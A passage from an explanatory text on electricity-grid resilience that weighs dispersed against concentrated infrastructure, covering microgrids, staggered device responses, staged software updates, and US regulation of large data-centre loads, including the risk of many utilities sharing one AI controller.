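Whether the company should prefer ten sites depends on how harm grows with the size of the failure. If the grid can replace 500 megawatts at once, only a larger loss causes a blackout. The chance of that is 1 per cent a year with one site, but about 1 in 5 billion with ten independent sites, because at least six would have to fail together. But if even a small site could do serious harm, as a chemical store next to a school could, ten sites would cause nearly ten times as many harmful accidents.

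The last row of the table matters most for AI. Spreading infrastructure across ten buildings in ten states doesn't protect it from a fault in the controller that all of them run. Using ten different controllers would help, but probably less than the second row suggests, because AI models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

### Microgrids

A microgrid is a small electricity network, such as one serving a campus or village, that can supply itself when the main grid fails. In a process called islanding, a switch disconnects it from the main grid, local generators or batteries take over control of frequency and voltage, and the operator cuts off any demand they cannot meet. After the earthquake of March 2011, a microgrid in Sendai, Japan, kept essential equipment running in nearby medical and care buildings during a blackout of more than two days. Its gas engines stopped at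 first, and batteries powered the most important equipment until staff restarted the engines.

Islanding loosens the connection to the wider grid, but the small network itself has less slack. In the earlier example, a 60,000-megawatt grid lost 1,000 megawatts and its frequency fell by 0.125 hertz per second. If an island with 10 megawatts of similar machines loses one megawatt, the same formula gives

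60 × 1 / (2 × 4 × 10) = 0.75 hertz per second

The frequency falls six times as fast, so the island needs very quick batteries or must cut customers off almost immediately.

Cost also limits the use of microgrids. The US National Renewable Energy Laboratory found in 2018 that American microgrids cost on average about $2 million to $4 million per megawatt, depending on the type. That may be worth paying for a hospital or water works, but probably not for every street. Microgrids could also add to a disturbance if many of them disconnected from the main grid at the same voltage, as the Virginia data centres did.

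### Delays, staggered settings and staged updates

A cheaper remedy is to stagger the responses. Since 2022, British rules have required most new home and workplace car chargers to wait a random period, up to ten minutes by default, before following a scheduled change. If the 200,000 home batteries in the earlier example did the same, power on the grid would change by about 100 megawatts a minute instead of 1,000 megawatts at once. The total change would be the same, so the delay would give dispatchers more time but no extra capacity.

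Random delays are useless for emergencies that last seconds, but Germany found another way to stagger disconnections. It had required small solar systems to disconnect whenever the grid's frequency reached 50.2 hertz. By 2011 so many homes had panels that this rule could have removed several large power stations' worth of supply at once. The government then ordered about 300,000 installations changed to disconnect at different frequencies. This is good evidence that staggering is practical and that it is much easier to require before the equipment is installed.

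Suppliers can stagger software updates too. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes, but many machines needed repair by hand. If the company had first sent it to 1 per cent of those computers and waited, about 85,000 would have crashed. A utility could likewise install a retrained controller on one street in a hundred first. That would reveal immediate faults, but not a fault that appears only in a rare cold spell.

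### Limits on large users and their suppliers

A grid operator can also limit the demand at each connection point. This would help if a single site failed, but it would have done little in Virginia, where the same voltage dip reached many sites. An operator there would need a limit for the whole district, or a rule that data centres stay connected through a dip.

American regulators have started with the second approach. POWER Magazine's *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards* reports that the July 2026 order from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) also told NERC to propose criteria for registering large computing loads, which could make their owners directly accountable under NERC's rules. According to the National Law Review's *Could Data Centers Become the Next NERC-Regulated Entities?* (2026), this may be the first time FERC has considered treating a class of electricity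 consumers this way. Patel (2026) reported in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* that NERC and PJM filed separate proposals on computing loads in November.

Regulators have done less to restrict how much power large users can draw. On 9 October FERC let PJM create a registry of users that need 50 megawatts or more, including their locations and how quickly their demand will grow. The registry will show PJM where demand is concentrated but will not disperse it. FERC rejected a plan to let large users connect without bringing matching new capacity if they agreed to cut their demand before emergencies. T&D World's *Largest US Grid Operator PJM Triggers ‘Maximum Gen Alert’* reports that FERC found the plan would intrude on the states' authority over retail rates and appeared to discriminate against large loads.

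Financial regulation offers a model for overseeing suppliers. In November 2025, European regulators designated 19 technology companies, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, as critical to the financial sector, a status that lets officials inspect them and recommend changes. An energy regulator with similar powers could ask which utilities use the same controller and test whether the grid would keep running if that controller failed. That would extend the N−1 rule from equipment to suppliers. The European scheme is too new to show whether such oversight prevents failures.

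### What dispersal costs

The oldest objection to dispersing infrastructure is that large systems are cheaper. The Christian Science Monitor's *How complexity science can help keep the lights on* points out that large-scale production and distribution have cost less for more than a century, and that utilities linked their grids partly to gain backup. If ten separate grids each have a largest power station of 500 megawatts, each grid needs 500 megawatts of reserves to cover the loss of that station, or 5,000 megawatts in total. If the grids are connected, they need only 500 megawatts between them to cover one such failure.

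The Texas grid's separation from its neighbors worsened its power shortage in February 2021, when cold weather disabled power stations and operators had to cut off as much as 20,000 megawatts of demand. A joint inquiry by FERC and NERC found that Texas could import only about 1,200 megawatts, while better-connected grids to its north and east brought in roughly 13,000.

Perrow replied that economies of scale are often smaller than companies claim. He cited government figures showing that one common type of gas plant reached its best efficiency at 400 megawatts, so nobody needed to build 1,000-megawatt plants to save money. This argument works well for power stations but not for the wires that connect them. In 2014 Benjamin Carreras, David Newman and Ian Dobson simulated grids of different sizes and found that an intermediate size best balanced the benefits of connection against the risk of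 large failures. Their result comes from a model, but it fits the Texas case better than a general preference for small or large grids does.

Dispersal also means more parties to coordinate, and so more ways for their equipment to interact. In *Getting to Catastrophe*, Perrow (2012) answered that a modular system can be less interactively complex than an integrated one, because engineers can test each module separately and a failure in one need not spread. This holds if the modules affect each other only through a few known connections. Batteries and data centres on the same wires share a voltage, so they are not separate modules even if they have different owners.

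High-reliability theorists worry that small operators may lack the specialists, spare staff and practice that made aircraft carriers and California's control room safe. If this raised each small site's chance of failure from 1 to 3 per cent, the expected loss would triple to 30 megawatts, but the chance of six or more of the ten independent sites failing together would still be only about 1 in 7 million. Dispersal would then cause more small failures but still protect against the largest ones.

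Perrow thought the chemical industry showed that bigger was not safer, because its larger plants had more accidents. But a plant that handles more material has more opportunities for accidents, so a fair comparison would count accidents per ton. His better argument was that small operators can share expertise, as American utilities did through the research institute they funded together. A small utility that cannot build or test its own controller will probably buy one from a supplier. If ten utilities choose the same product, they will still bear the costs of running ten sites, but a single flaw in the product could cause failures at all of them.
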